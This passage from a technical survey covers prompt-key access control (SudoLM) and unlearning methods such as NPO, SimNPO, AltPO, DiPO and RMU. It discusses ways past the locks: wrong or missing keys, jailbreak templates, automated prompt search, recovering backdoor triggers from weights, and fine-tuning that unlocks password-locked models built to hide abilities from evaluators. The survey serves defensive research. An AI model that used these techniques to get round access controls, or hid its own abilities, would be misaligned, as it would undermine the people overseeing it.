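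The MMLU scores without the key are more worrying. The three medical models score 45.2, 54.9 and 63.9, almost the same as with the key. Clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine make up about 5% of MMLU, so if Llama 3 had dropped to guessing on those subjects, its average should have fallen by about two points. The models therefore probably still reveal the restricted knowledge in multiple-choice exams. Either the scoring gave them no chance to refuse, or a refusal learned from patients' messages does not carry over to exam questions.

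### How often the models answered without the key

Liu and colleagues score the gate by accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model treated correctly. Precision is the share of its answers that it was right to give, and recall is the share it answered of the questions it should have answered. On medicine, precision was at least 99.5% and recall was 100%. On TOFU, precision ranged from 98.26% to 99.88% and recall from 95.30% to 98.07%.

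The TOFU precision looks reassuring only because so few of the questions should be refused. A model that answers everything scores 90.91% accuracy on this test, which implies ten questions to answer for every one to refuse. This ratio is consistent with TOFU's size, which gives 4,000 questions to answer (3,600 public ones and 400 restricted ones with the key) and the same 400 restricted questions to refuse without the key.

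With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the number of keyless restricted questions that the model answered is

$$4000\,R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

Llama 2 7B has a recall of 0.9743, so it answered about 3,897 of the questions it should have. Its precision is 0.9826, so it gave about 3,966 answers in total, and the other 69 went to people without a key. The reported accuracy gives the same count. The number of medical leaks can be calculated in the same way, with three questions to answer for every two to refuse.

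| Model | TOFU questions answered without the key | Medical questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 of 400 (17%) | 0.75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 of 400 (1%) | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 400 (11%) | 0.5% |

The model did not refuse these questions, though some of its answers may have been wrong. Still, failing to refuse one in six unauthorised questions, even without an attack, is weak access control. The paper's results table nonetheless lists only "Refusal" for all three TOFU models without the key.

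The gap between the domains probably comes from how easy each is to recognise. GPT-4 wrote the public questions in the medical test to be unrelated to medicine, so the model can distinguish them by topic. In TOFU, the public and restricted questions are all about invented authors, so the model has to distinguish them by name. A real domain has plenty of easy cases but also borderline ones, like the question about which vegetables are rich in vitamin K. The medical test barely covers borderline cases. The TOFU test is harder in this respect, but it seems to reuse the training questions, because it covers all 400 restricted ones. The model could do worse on questions with unfamiliar wording.

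### Wrong keys

Liu and colleagues simulated guessing by drawing ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens) and putting them in front of restricted questions. Every model refused every time in both domains.

Llama 2 7B answered 17% of restricted TOFU questions with no key and supposedly none with a wrong key, which is hard to reconcile. An unfamiliar string might make the model more likely to refuse, or the two tests might have used different questions. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the difference, though it suggests an attacker could get more answers by leaving the key out than by guessing it wrong.

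They also conclude that the model requires an exact match. Random keys can't establish this because they share almost no tokens with the real key. Changing, removing or moving a single token of the real key would be a better test. Work on malicious backdoors gives some reason to expect that near matches would also unlock the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered, though a string of ten random tokens may behave differently. Even if the model were fairly tolerant of errors in the key, blind guessing would be hopeless with $10^{45}$ possibilities, so the serious threats are attacks that need no key and leaks of the key itself. Liu and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning nor adaptive prompts, which an attacker revises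 in response to the model's replies.

### Later tests of prompt keys

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, compared SudoLM with their own method. They replaced SudoLM's random key with permission labels in the system prompt, one for each field in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. This let them test a case missing from the original paper, in which the user has a valid label for the wrong field. Without any attack, SudoLM failed to refuse 79% to 100% of these questions, depending on the model. When the user had only a public label, it failed to refuse 4% to 18%, but this rose to 99.9% on Qwen3-1.7B and 66% on Mistral-7B when the prompt restricted the style of the reply.

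These poor results probably reflect the training more than SudoLM itself. Li and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for their own method on the same data. In their tuning experiments, their own method failed to distinguish authorised from unauthorised users even at $10^{-5}$. Their SudoLM version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on WMDP with the correct label, about the same as guessing, so it had little knowledge left to leak. They also counted any response without the word "Sorry" as a successful attack.

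Li and colleagues' own method trains the model to write a short check before each reply, stating which permission the question needs, which one the user has, and whether they match. Attack success stayed at or below 0.3% for users with the wrong label, but reached 9% for public users on Qwen3-1.7B. The written check does affect the reply, since inserting a contradiction at any step for an authorised user raised refusals from 0% to 100%. This shows that a forged denial works, but not whether a forged approval, which an attacker would want, would work too.

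The best evidence on adaptive prompts comes from *Locket*, in which He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) trained a password-locked baseline to refuse when the password was missing. They then attacked it with several kinds of automated prompt search, assuming an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model. Simple jailbreaks failed, but the strongest search got past the refusal 68% to 97% of the time. Success again means only that the reply contained no refusal phrase. The baseline's training recipe differed from SudoLM's but taught the same behaviour, and nothing in SudoLM's training prepares it for such prompts.

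He et al. also tried locking more than one ability. Liu et al. had suggested using several keys as future work, to give different groups of users different levels of access. A DeepSeek model that normally scored 0.40 on maths problems scored 0 without the password once maths was locked. Locking database queries as well nearly undid the maths lock, raising the maths score without the password back to 0.35.

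### Leaked and recovered keys

A prompt key is a shared password. Anyone who sees it can copy it, and the model has no way to verify who is using it. SudoLM's key is also fixed during training, so a hospital that discovers a leak has to retrain the model to change the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key must be managed carefully and that the method lacks flexibility.

*sudoLLM* (2025), a different method despite its similar name, never gives users the secret. A trusted component outside the main model rewrites every query so that its wording encodes the user's authorisation. Copying an authorised user's query doesn't give an unauthorised user access, because the component rewrites it according to the sender's authorisation. The protection still fails if someone steals an authorised user's login.

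If the weights are public, someone may be able to recover the key from them even if nobody leaks it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model. In one case the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

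This reveals only one token, but that is little reassurance for a developer, even though the other nine tokens in a SudoLM key would have no meaning to help an attacker guess them. Khilar found that adding a training penalty for detectability defeats the method without weakening the backdoor. A developer could presumably hide a legitimate key in the same way, which would be a better defence. The experiments used small models, so it is unclear whether keys are as easy to read in larger ones.

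### Fine-tuning a password-locked model

Someone who has the model's weights may not need the key. The evidence goes back to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with hidden abilities. They wanted to test whether safety evaluators could uncover those abilities, not to restrict access to them.

Their model imitated a strong model when given the password and a much weaker one, such as Pythia-1B, when not. Without the password, it therefore gave poor answers where SudoLM would refuse. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code and answering MMLU questions. The researchers then fine-tuned each locked model on good answers without using the password.

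For the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

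Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one locked area, such as one group of MMLU subjects, usually recovered performance in the others too, though less evenly on MMLU than in maths. This happened even when every area had its own password. If a hospital gave cardiology and oncology separate keys, fine-tuning on one could therefore unlock the other. Demonstrations from an area that had never been locked did not help much.

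Reinforcement learning sometimes worked without any demonstrations, using only a signal for whether each answer was right. It recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining bugs, provided the locked model already produced some good answers. It did worse in maths, where a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever found a correct solution to reinforce. In a toy task with small models, undoing locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data as undoing locks added by fine-tuning.

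Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the abilities they hid in their model may be unusually easy to bring back, because they had trained it to perform well with the password. The same reasoning applies to SudoLM, whose keyed pairs also train the model to give good answers. Nobody has run the same test on SudoLM, but there is little reason to expect its lock to hold up better. *The Elicitation Game* studied more models whose hidden abilities are revealed by a password. According to He and colleagues, it added circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts internal activations, which made the abilities harder to recover but damaged others that were meant to stay available.

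### Holding the key in the service layer

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) introduces a method that can keep the credential out of the prompt. The service layer, the software that receives requests and passes them to the model, can check the user and give the model the role that applies. It can also read a key from the prompt, but Khan recommends the first option.

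The training data contains each request twice, once with the key and once without. The model learns to give the normal answer when the key is present and to output a marker meaning "blocked" when it is absent. Extra code just before the output layer also scrambles the hidden state by reordering, sign-flipping and reflecting its coordinates. The scrambling preserves lengths and angles, so it has an exact inverse, which restores the original hidden state for authorised requests. The scrambling changes with each request, so an attacker can't learn one fixed way to reverse it.

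Khan tried three roles (general use, code and maths) on two small models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the right key produced suitable output for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a key for another role did so for 3% to 8%. The benchmark samples had only 20 items each. In authorised use, the code slowed generation by about 40%, and Llama scored 0.67 on a sample of maths problems, compared with 0.94 for the original model.

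In normal operation, though, an unauthorised request never reaches the scrambler, because the service returns the "blocked" marker without generating anything. An ordinary access check in the serving software therefore protects the model. This is a good way to protect a hosted model, and the key no longer has to pass through the user's prompt. But the check accepts or rejects whole requests by role, so it does not solve the harder problem of recognising which questions belong to a restricted domain. Khan assumes that nobody can remove the extra code, which rules out this protection for open-weight models. Khan also did no adversarial testing.

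### Password rules without any training

A developer could skip the training and instead put a secret and a password in the system prompt, with an instruction to reveal the secret only to someone who gives the password. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested this with PasswordEval, a set of 500 such scenarios. The secret is in the prompt rather than the weights, so PasswordEval measures whether a model can enforce a password rule, not whether it can withhold a field of knowledge.

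The best models of the time withheld secrets from unauthorised users more reliably than they revealed them to authorised ones. GPT-4o always withheld the secret when the password was missing or wrong, but revealed it only 83% of the time when the password was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly withheld it 99.8% of the time and correctly revealed it 95.4% of the time. Smaller open-weight models leaked more, and Qwen-3 4B revealed the password itself in 36% of unauthorised requests.

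A fixed jailbreak template presented the request as hypothetical and denied that any password rule existed. With this template, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld only 40% of secrets, down from 100%. GPT-4o still withheld them all, but it complied only 38% of the time when the template came with the correct password. It seems to have reacted to the template rather than the password.

Reasoning did not reliably help. Models that write out their reasoning before replying often mentioned the password in it, even when the final answer was safe. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the password appeared in the reasoning summaries that users can see. This problem is specific to passwords written in the prompt, since a SudoLM user without the key sends a prompt that does not contain it. Sam and colleagues recommend checking passwords with external tools and perhaps giving the model no access to confidential information.

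Newer models still struggle with authorisation. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on actions such as sending a client's contact list. Each test is a pair of identical requests, one authorised and one not, and the model passes only if it acts on the first and declines the second. When the prompts contained no information about authorisation, the two prompts in each pair were the same, so the 5.8% of pairs that the models passed can only be chance. When the prompts included the user's permissions and the verified source of each document, the models passed 49%.

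Siu and colleagues then calculated that a perfect outside check, which blocks every unauthorised action, would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out many authorised requests. The researchers conclude that authorisation checks belong in the software around the model. Similarly, a model that restricts medical knowledge can still refuse to answer after a service has correctly verified a physician's identity. The service therefore needs something to switch to after the check, such as a less restricted model, a detachable adapter or, as in Tiered Language Models, a different arrangement of the same weights.

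## Unlearning a domain from negative examples alone

A key makes sense only if some users should have the knowledge. If nobody should, the developer can try to remove the answers from the model, and the simplest methods need only examples of what to forget. The training data would pair the warfarin question with "Vitamin K" as the answer to avoid, and would include no preferred reply.

### Why gradient ascent destroys the model

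Ordinary training makes an answer more likely by lowering the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Running training backwards is meant to undo it, but this loss has no lower bound because the logarithm of a probability has none. Cutting the probability of "Vitamin K" from 0.5 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 8.5. Cutting it again to 0.00000001 lowers the loss by another 9.2, although no user could notice the difference.

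In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced the damage to the size of each training step. In a simple classifier, a step changes a label's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the label's current probability. Ordinary training moves $p$ towards 1, so the steps shrink, but gradient ascent moves $p$ towards 0, so the steps approach full size as the model forgets the example, and stay large. These steps keep changing the weights behind "Vitamin K", which also help to produce many other answers.

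Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of TOFU's invented authors. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned about those authors, rose briefly and then fell as the model broke down. With two authors to forget, the best result came at the sixth training step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop for a different forget set.

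### How NPO slows the divergence

Their replacement, negative preference optimisation (NPO), starts from the DPO loss for one pair, $-\log \sigma(\beta(\rho^+ - \rho^-))$, where the log-ratios $\rho$ record how far each response has moved from the reference model. A forget set supplies only rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop $\rho^+$ and multiply by $2/\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

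Dropping the chosen response has the same effect as pairing every unwanted answer with an imaginary reply whose probability never changes. Writing the loss with this pairing shows that it cannot fall below zero.

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta} = 2\sigma(\beta\rho)$$

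where $\rho$ is now the log-ratio of the unwanted answer. Gradient ascent has the same gradient with $w = 1$ throughout. For each example, NPO pushes in the same direction, but the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. The value of $\beta$ determines how soon this happens:

| Log-ratio $\rho$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.5$ |
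|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.00009 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | below 0.000001 |

The log-ratio is summed over the whole answer, so it can reach −20 without an extreme change in any one token. A 20-token answer reaches −20 when each token is about 2.7 times less likely than before.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$ goes to 1 for any fixed ratio, so $w$ goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The values of $w$ in the column for $\beta = 0.01$ are already close to 1.

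To see the weight's effect over a whole run, suppose that every full-weight step lowers an answer's log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent reaches a log-ratio of −50 after 50 steps and −100 after 100, while NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ needs about 760 and 110,000 steps respectively. Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so NPO still diverges but much more slowly. The proof does not cover language models, but on TOFU the forget quality of the NPO models levelled off after several passes through the data instead of falling sharply.

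Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Adding the same term to gradient ascent gives gradient difference, or GradDiff. Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 while making a model forget 10% of TOFU. As expected, general usefulness rose throughout this range. Surprisingly, forget quality also rose until $\lambda$ reached 2, then fell. They suggest that the retain examples preserve the sentence patterns of the answers while NPO changes the facts, which is roughly how a model that never learned the facts would behave.

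### The original TOFU results

In 2024, these were the best results on TOFU. When the forget set was 1% of the data, several methods passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with the retain loss passed and kept most of the model's general usefulness. It was also the only method to pass at 20% and 30%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the model forget half of the data, or 100 authors. With the default weights, forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 brought it above 0.05 and kept the usefulness score above 0.55, compared with about 0.62 before unlearning. With $\lambda = 12$, the method passed even when the forget set was 90% of the data.

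This is weaker evidence that the method can restrict a real domain than it seems. Passing means only that a test on at most 300 questions found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one never taught the material. For the forget sets of up to 10%, Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods at the point in training where each had its best forget quality. A developer restricting virology cannot find that point in the same way, because they have no never-taught model to compare with.

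### Where the probability goes

When one answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely, and the NPO loss does not specify which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, investigated whether the training nonetheless has a consistent direction. They let NPO finish, collected the final model's answers to held-out questions, and went back to checkpoints saved along the way. At each one, they calculated whether the next NPO step would make those final answers more likely:

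$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ is the ordinary loss on the final answers, and a positive $\delta$ means that the step moves towards them.

The score was positive throughout when two Llama-3.2 models were trained with NPO to forget ten TOFU authors. NPO therefore steadily steers a model towards particular replacement answers that nobody chose. The same score stayed near zero for two reinforcement learning methods, so not all training does this. With DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, the steering came mostly from the chosen responses, and the rejected ones had no clear effect of this kind.

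The output that replaces an unlearned answer can state the same fact in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to the softmax behaviour that can also make a DPO refusal less likely. Probability moves to outputs that were already likely, and many of these are paraphrases. Measurements during training fit this account. NPO kept probability in the likely paraphrases throughout, while gradient ascent moved it there at first and then destroyed the paraphrases along with everything else.

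*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) tested NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books from a model. On news, the score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 58.29 to 2.53, well below the 20.75 of a model retrained without them. The score on questions about their content fell only from 62.93 to 56.93, compared with 33.32 for the retrained model. NPO had removed the wording but left most of the knowledge. That may be good enough for copyright, but it is close to failure when the aim is to restrict knowledge of a domain.

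A developer could penalise more answers, but this creates a problem that *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) calls the suppression-scope dilemma. Suppose training holds the total probability of a set of answers below some limit $\alpha$. If the set contains "vitamin K" but not "phytonadione", training does not limit the probability of "phytonadione". If the set contains the name of every vitamin, the model can no longer behave as if it had never learned medicine, because an untaught model would almost always guess some vitamin. This conflict arises whenever the untaught model would give the penalised answers a total probability above $\alpha$. A developer who only wants to hide the fact may not mind suppressing the wrong guesses too, since nobody needs them.

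NPO can also make a model answer with nonsense rather than paraphrases. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to judge whether answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. After NPO on 10% of TOFU, the score was 0.20, compared with 1.0 for the retrained model. The same NPO model comfortably passed on forget quality, with a score of 0.68. Forget quality doesn't detect the problem because it compares the probabilities of prepared sentences and doesn't measure what the model writes.

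Both failures can occur in one experiment. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a model's replies after unlearning with NPO. The model still said that one invented author writes in English, a fact NPO was supposed to remove. Asked about another author's award, it repeated "hopefully nor" over and over.

### What the variants change

**SimNPO.** Fan and colleagues attribute several of NPO's problems to the reference model. Training starts from that model, so every answer has a weight close to 1 during the first pass through the data. NPO is then almost the same as gradient ascent, and much of the loss in usefulness happens early. NPO also aims to lower every answer's probability relative to its starting point. A hundredfold cut would take one answer from 0.9 to 0.009 and another from 0.001 to 0.00001, although the second was already so unlikely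 that it hardly needed cutting.

SimNPO removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

If $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the gradient weight becomes

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2\bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}$$

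With $\beta = 3.5$, the second factor is 0.82 when $\bar{p} = 0.9$ and 0.0006 when $\bar{p} = 0.1$. An answer the model hardly knew therefore gets little training from the first step onward. Dividing by $|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. Under NPO, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half.

When Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to forget ten authors, SimNPO achieved a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with usefulness almost the same at 0.58. On MUSE news, SimNPO lowered the score on questions about the articles to 44.84. This improves on NPO's 56.93 but is well above the retrained model's 33.32.

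Mekala and colleagues' **AltPO** addresses the nonsensical outputs by training the model to give alternative answers. The original model is prompted to rewrite each forget-set answer with different facts. Training then uses the DPO loss, with the invented answer as the chosen response and the true one as the rejected response, plus a retain loss. The method therefore no longer trains on negative examples alone. It differs from "I don't know" training because each replacement fits its question and resembles an answer the model might have produced anyway, so the weights need to change less.

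On 10% of TOFU, the score for sensible answers rose from NPO's 0.20 to 0.86, and forget quality from 0.68 to 0.74. General usefulness was 0.62, the same as before unlearning.

The drawback is that the model learns to state falsehoods. Mekala and colleagues sample several alternatives for each question so that the model does not become confident in any one of them, and suggest filtering out low-certainty replies afterwards. False answers about invented authors may be harmless. In medicine, a fluent but false claim that vitamin D reverses warfarin could hurt someone, and a refusal would be much safer.

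**Distribution preference optimisation (DiPO).** Qin and colleagues wanted a positive signal that nobody has to write. At each position in an answer, they take the model's raw token scores, or logits, $z$. They copy the highest ones (the top 5%, for example) into a vector $m$ and set the rest of that vector to zero. They then build two next-token distributions:

$$q_{\text{remember}} = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m), \qquad q_{\text{forget}} = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m)$$

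Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. After "Vitamin", the first distribution would make "K" even more likely, while the second would move probability to less obvious tokens. DiPO treats them as a preference pair. For any model $\pi$, let

$$\Delta(\pi) = D(q_{\text{remember}} \,\|\, \pi) - D(q_{\text{forget}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over all positions. On the forget set, the loss is

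$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(\pi_\theta) - \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

Minimising it moves the model towards $q_{\text{forget}}$ and away from $q_{\text{remember}}$. On the retain set, the two distributions swap roles.

The method lowers the probability of likely tokens whether or not they convey the fact, so a common word like "the" can become less likely too. Qin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the method suppresses only a small part of a very large vocabulary.

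On 10% of TOFU, DiPO reached an average forget quality of 0.86, compared with 0.45 for NPO with a retain loss. Its best run scored 0.86, against 0.58 for the best run of AltPO. DiPO had little advantage in forgetting news articles, where it scored 53.22 on questions about the text it was meant to forget, close to NPO's 54.6. It preserved other knowledge much better, scoring 51.46 on the retain questions against NPO's 40.5. One of the TOFU examples presented as a success is debatable. Asked about an author who writes in English, the DiPO model replied that her newest works are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English".

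### Comparisons under a common framework

Published results differ between papers. Mekala and colleagues reported an average forget quality of 0.74 for AltPO on 10% of TOFU, but Qin and colleagues got only 0.58 in their best run. Differences in tuning probably explain much of the gap, so comparisons are more informative when one team tunes every method.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ran eight methods on 10% of TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, allowing 27 tuning trials for each. They first checked the measures on 30 models trained on the facts and 30 that were not. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, separated the two groups with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Simple word overlap scored 0.79.

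Each method's scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness combine several measures. The privacy score is high when an attacker trying to detect the forgotten data does no better than on a model that was never trained on it.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
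| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods overall, but GradDiff ranked first when the privacy score was excluded. The model that was never taught the facts scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it still gives some probability to the right answers. A method that scores much higher has made those answers unnaturally unlikely, which an attacker can detect. As with consistent refusals, this matters when deleting someone's data but hardly matters when a domain is openly restricted, so the last column is the better guide for restricted domains.

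NPO and DPO are almost level in both rankings, so dropping the chosen response gained little here when both methods were tuned equally. Tuning also affects the privacy scores, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings only by forgetting and usefulness, which favours settings that forget too much.

GradDiff's first place does not hold up when the quality of its text is judged. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same framework to tune seven methods on six models with one to eight billion parameters. A language model judged the replies to forget-set questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. The original models scored between 5.0 and 6.3, while GradDiff stayed below 0.4 on all six. NPO scored 4.5 on the smallest Llama model but only 1.0 on the largest. SimNPO wrote better replies than NPO on five of the six models and had a better statistical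 balance of forgetting and retention on all six. A newer method, BS-T, which also adds weighting to gradient ascent, clearly beat both.

Much of the practical work in using these methods is tuning. Yang and colleagues found that the training loss kept improving while the balance of forgetting and retention first got better and then got worse, so a developer cannot use the loss to decide when to stop. Settings that worked for one model or dataset often failed on another. To address this, they train two unlearned models and search for a good weighted average of their weights and the original model's, using a quick test of extraction strength. For NPO on the smallest Llama model, this raised the statistical score from 5.7 to 7.1 and cut computing time by about 70%.

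Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on WMDP. With no attempt to get around the unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell from 52.8% to 28.6% after NPO and 29.0% after SimNPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to about 50% with both methods, and to 44.4% with GradDiff. Virology and computer security make up only about 2% of MMLU, so most of that loss must come from subjects nobody meant to restrict.

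## Unlearning by changing internal representations

DPO and NPO set targets for a model's output and leave training to find internal changes that meet them. A developer can also target the internal computation directly. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical seven-billion-parameter model. Each layer takes the token's hidden state as input and adds something to it. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. For the warfarin question, early layers might bring together facts about warfarin, and later ones might turn those facts into the words "Vitamin K". If the early activations become unusable, the later layers lack the information they need to produce the answer, even though their own weights haven't changed.

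### Scrambling activations with RMU

The standard method of this kind is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the test itself. The developer picks a layer and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Fine-tuning then moves the layer's activations on forget-set text towards a scaled copy of that vector:

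$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the layer's activation vector for token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets the length of the target. On retain-set text, a second loss keeps the activations close to those of the frozen reference model, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$:

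$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The weight $\alpha$ was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. These values are large because the retain loss starts at zero, since the two models are identical before training, and has to stay very small.

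The direction of $u$ does not seem to matter much. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, so they switched to a random direction. Their explanation is that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer.

RMU takes little compute because it changes only the MLP weights in a chosen layer (the seventh in Zephyr and Mixtral, the fifteenth in Yi) and the two layers before it. It also needs only text, without questions, answers or refusals. The forget set was the research papers behind the WMDP questions for biology, and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but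 RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget set, because it then did not teach the model the unlearned material again.

A fixed $c$ can be counterproductive in layers where activations are already longer than $c$, because the forget loss then shrinks them. Adaptive RMU, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, avoids this by scaling the target to a multiple of the original activation's length. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU's changes to the weights are not interpretable, so a developer can't inspect them to see what the model has lost. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for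 Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still used RMU as a baseline in May of that year.

### The original WMDP scores

Li and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2024, in per cent, before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

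Guessing on these four-option questions scores about 25%, so a model that knows the answers to a share $k$ of them and guesses the rest has an accuracy of $k + (1-k)/4$. By this estimate, Zephyr knew about 52% of the biology answers before RMU and about 8% afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the remaining 8%, because the standard error on 1,273 questions is only about 1.2 percentage points. Some of it may come from options that a reader could rule out without knowing any biology.

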